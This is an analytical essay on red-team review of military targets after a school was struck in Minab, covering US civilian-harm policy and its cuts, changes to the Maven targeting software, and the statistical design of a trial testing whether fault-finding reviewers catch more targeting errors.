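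The department asked for two red-team staff at each of eight commands, rising to four, and for four more at each subordinate command responsible for strikes. US forces hit roughly 460 targets a day in the early part of the Iran war. Two people working twelve hours a day could have spent about three minutes on each target. Before the war, the same two people could have checked 1,000 planned targets in two weeks, spending 20 minutes on each.

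What they could have found in 20 minutes depends on the data they had. The action plan addresses this under a different objective, which gives each command a Civilian Environment Team. These teams were to draw on intelligence, open sources, civil society and foreign governments, and each was eventually to have four people, such as an intelligence analyst and an urban planner. The department also wanted to add information about civilians to its authoritative intelligence databases. That information could have helped with an entry like the one for the Minab school, whereas a devil's advocate with only the old entry could have done little more than notice its age.

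The Department of Defense's *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response* (2023), a binding instruction that took effect that December, requires commands to have processes for reducing misidentification. It mentions red teaming only as an example of how to do so, so a command could comply without a red team. Commands must also have processes through which aid organisations and others can propose sites for no-strike lists. These proposals bring in outside evidence more directly than red teaming does, since a school on such a list has protection before any reviewer looks at the target.

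The plan's objective on misidentification and the instruction's procedures for planning and operations don't give red teams the power to stop a strike. They also don't require anyone to count how many wrong nominations a red team catches or how many correct ones it opposes. The table compares these arrangements with the changes Central Command made after the Minab strike.

| Arrangement | Who challenges | Evidence | When | Power to stop a strike | Published effect on errors |
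|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kabul recommendation, 2021 | Someone in the strike cell | What the cell already sees | Before a rapid self-defence strike | None described | None |
| Action plan, 2022 | Two to four red-team staff per command | Unspecified; other teams gather data on civilians | Throughout targeting | None given | None |
| Instruction, 2023 | Each command decides | Each command decides | Planned and rapid targeting | None given | None |
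| Maven changes, 2026 | Analysts, prompted by software | Military databases and more open sources | Before a commander authorises the strike | None; commanders decide | None |

### Cuts before any results

The programme had little time to produce results. The Center for Civilians in Conflict (CIVIC, 2024) found that the department had set up new bodies, but that many planned actions were delayed because the instruction came out late. Stars and Stripes (2026) reports that officials proposed major changes to the programme after February 2025, about 14 months after the instruction appeared. Hegseth announced no decision on the proposals, but funding for parts of the programme ended. Army Times' *Congress clashes with Pentagon over civilian harm reduction program* reports that the proposals included eliminating or greatly reducing the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which was supposed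 to lead research and training.

The Center shrank from 40 people in January 2025 to nine by the end of the year, according to The Intercept. By then it had given basic training to 212 people from the commands and other agencies. Officials said the remaining staff could not investigate major incidents such as Minab. The Center also scrapped a database of civilian harm records and began developing an AI assistant to speed up assessments. The assistant may save staff time, but without the database it will be harder to find out which kinds of targeting error recur.

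Hegseth polled top commanders on three options, then cut the Pentagon's civilian-protection programme over their unanimous objections, according to New Hampshire Public Radio's *Pentagon explores partially restoring civilian protection program* (2026). Rose and Allam (2026) report in *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* that US forces have killed hundreds of noncombatants since the cuts and that the Pentagon may restore part of the programme.

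Current and former officials told Allam (2026), in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*, that the programme's policies would almost certainly have reduced the harm. They may be right, but the deaths since the cuts can't show it, because the administration also lowered the level of authorisation needed for lethal force, widened the categories of target and went to war with Iran. Even a comparison that accounted for these changes would measure only the programme's overall effect, so it couldn't separate the effect of the red teams from that of the better data on civilians.

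The DoD Office of Inspector General (2026) set out to assess how effectively the department had implemented the plan and whether it had followed the plan's guidance. Such an evaluation can establish whether a command has a red team, but not whether the team catches errors. There appear to be no published figures on how many nominations any US red team has challenged or how often those challenges were correct.

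### What changed after Minab

Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir, which makes the Maven Smart System, made dozens of changes to the software after the strike. According to The Yeshiva World's summary of Bloomberg's reporting, Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag anomalies and inconsistencies, and help analysts work out whether a building is military or civilian. The military has added more open-source intelligence and now reviews and refreshes planned targets more strictly before authorising a strike.

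These changes address the known failure in Minab more directly than a devil's advocate would. But Maven can't correct the military's authoritative databases. If an analyst removes a flagged school from today's list and nobody corrects the database entry, the building can reappear on another list. The analyst's 2019 note about the Minab school never reached the database. Someone therefore needs the duty and the authority to correct the entry whenever a flag is confirmed.

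The flags could also save a lot of time if they are selective. Nobody has published the real rates, but suppose that 20 of 1,000 targets are buildings that have changed use, and that Maven flags 16 of them along with a tenth of the other 980. Analysts would then have 114 flags to check, which would take 38 hours at 20 minutes each, compared with 233 hours for the age warnings on 700 targets in the earlier example.

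Engineers could estimate these rates by running the new software on the target lists from February. It would probably flag the Minab school, but this would be weak evidence because the engineers changed it with that case in mind. A better test would use changed buildings they had not seen while working on the software.

### Is a check by the same software independent?

Maven finds potential targets by cross-referencing open sources with military databases (Defense One, 2026). If it then checks a nomination against the same records, it can find contradictions, such as a building listed as a barracks in one database and a clinic in another, but it cannot find an error that appears in every record.

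A check by software or a person is independent to the extent that its evidence could be right when the nomination's evidence is wrong. A program that compares a new satellite image with one from 2013 meets this test for a building that has gained a fence since then, even if the same company wrote the software that nominated the building.

In Kabul the team misread the data it had, so a challenger who saw the same data might have helped. In Minab the target record itself was wrong, so a challenger would have needed another source. An armed force can't know beforehand which kind of mistake it will make, so it has reason to want both a second interpretation and a second source.

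The new open-source data can provide a second source, but if Maven uses the same business listing to nominate a building and to check it, the check won't catch an error in the listing. An enemy can also edit public information, for example by listing an arms depot as a school. Analysts who accepted every such listing would reject correct nominations, so they need to find out who created a listing and when.

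Flags may also make reviewers less careful with anything unflagged. Suppose that without flags, reviewers catch 60 of 100 errors, including 12 of the 20 buildings that have changed use. With flags, they catch about 15 of those 20. If their detection rate for the other 80 errors falls from 60 to 56 per cent, the gain disappears. The prescribing experiment found a much larger drop when the software failed to flag a dangerous medicine, so a drop of this size is quite possible.

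### A fair trial

A trial could test the instruction to find fault separately from the extra time and data that usually come with it. Researchers would recruit analysts who vet targets and randomly assign them to three groups. The first group would decide whether each nomination may go forward. The second would be told to find reasons each nomination is wrong, then approve or reject it. The third would see the evidence without the machine's label, record what they think the site or person is, then see the nomination and decide.

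All three groups would get the same files, the same searchable sources and the same time, say 20 minutes per file, including the third group's first judgement. Every analyst would fill in the same form and give a reason for either answer, because people let errors through when rejecting takes more work than approving. The software should record which sources analysts open and when, so that researchers can see whether any benefit from fault-finding comes from leading analysts to more useful evidence.

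The researchers would use archived cases in a closed exercise. They would need nominations that later evidence had shown to be correct, as well as errors of all five classes: misidentification, wrong affiliation, changed use, wrong location and unreported civilians. They should score the last class separately, because there the analyst should object to the strike without disputing the target's identity. The analyst should be able to find evidence of each error, though not always in the file itself, because the researchers can't use an error that no available source reveals to compare the groups.

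Every case should appear in all three groups, so that no group gets an easier set. Scorers who don't know each analyst's group should check whether each rejection names the actual error. The third group's queue also needs some sites that the machine did not nominate. These would not count in the comparison, but they would add to that group's work.

The researchers should give half the files in every group a source that the nominating software did not use, such as a current register of schools. This would show whether a second source helps more than a change of instructions. If the register raised detection of changed buildings from 30 to 70 per cent, about 21 files containing this error with the register and 21 without it would usually be enough to show the difference.

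Suppose the first group detects 60 per cent of errors and rejects 10 per cent of correct nominations, like the reviewer in the earlier worked example, and the fault-finding group detects 75 per cent of errors. The table shows how the interpretation of this result depends on how many correct nominations the fault-finding group rejects.

| False rejections by fault-finders | Their d' (first group: 1.5) | Effect of the instruction |
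|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.0 | Better at telling wrong from correct |
| 14% | 1.8 | Somewhat better, and readier to reject |
| 20% | 1.5 | Only readier to reject |
| 25% | 1.3 | Readier to reject, and worse at telling them apart |

Analysts should also grade their doubt about each file, so that the researchers can compare the groups at every level of readiness to reject.

### How many nominations?

The standard formula for comparing two rates gives the number of wrong nominations that each group must judge:

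n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two detection rates. The 1.96 sets the risk of finding a difference where there is none at 5 per cent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of finding a real one (the test's power). For rates of 60 and 75 per cent, n is about 150. If one nomination in ten is wrong, each group must judge about 1,500 nominations, which takes 500 hours at 20 minutes each. If one in 50 is wrong, the number rises to 7,500.

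Researchers could save time by making half the nominations wrong, which would cut the total to 300 per group. But because of the low-prevalence effect, all three groups would probably do better than they would at work, and the differences between them might change too.

Detection rates alone can't show whether sensitivity (d') improved, and testing for that takes more cases. If the fault-finders detect 75 per cent of errors with no extra false rejections, each group needs about 180 wrong nominations to show a difference in d' with the same 80 per cent power. If their false rejections rise to 14 per cent, each group needs about 660, because the difference in d' is only about half as large. A trial with 150 wrong nominations per group could therefore easily find that fault-finders catch more errors without showing whether their sensitivity is higher.

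Comparing all three groups with each other makes a false positive more likely, and a common correction for this raises the number of errors needed from 150 to about 200. Comparisons within a single class of error are weaker still, because 150 errors spread evenly over five classes give each group only 30 of each to judge. With 30 errors, a measured detection rate of 60 per cent could mean a true rate from about 42 to 75 per cent.

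The formula also treats every judgement as independent, although one analyst's judgements tend to resemble each other. A careful analyst catches more than a careless one in file after file. To allow for this, researchers multiply n by

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of wrong nominations that each analyst judges and ρ is the correlation between two judgements by the same analyst. If each analyst judges ten wrong nominations, a ρ of 0.05 raises the 150 to about 218, and a ρ of 0.1 raises it to 285. Nobody has published ρ for target review, so a pilot study would have to estimate it.

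Recruiting more analysts is much better than giving each one more files. With 15 analysts per group and a ρ of 0.1, each group's judgements could never provide more information than 150 independent ones, however many files each analyst read. The errors must also vary. If 15 analysts all judge the same ten errors, their 150 judgements are little evidence of how reviewers would handle other errors.

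With a ρ of 0.05, the basic comparison needs 22 analysts per group, each reading 100 files that include ten errors. The three groups total 66 analysts working about 33 hours each, not counting the third group's extra sites. Researchers would probably have to recruit from several commands, since about 20 people can reportedly run a whole targeting cell with Maven. Even so, the study would cost far less than adding a permanent fault-finder to every cell without knowing whether fault-finders help.

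The trial would measure what reviewers detect, but commanders can overrule them, so a later exercise should record what commanders do with each objection. If fault-finders catch 75 per cent of errors and commanders act on 40 per cent of those objections, 30 per cent of the wrong strikes are stopped. If ordinary reviewers catch only 60 per cent of errors but commanders act on 60 per cent of their objections, 36 per cent are stopped.
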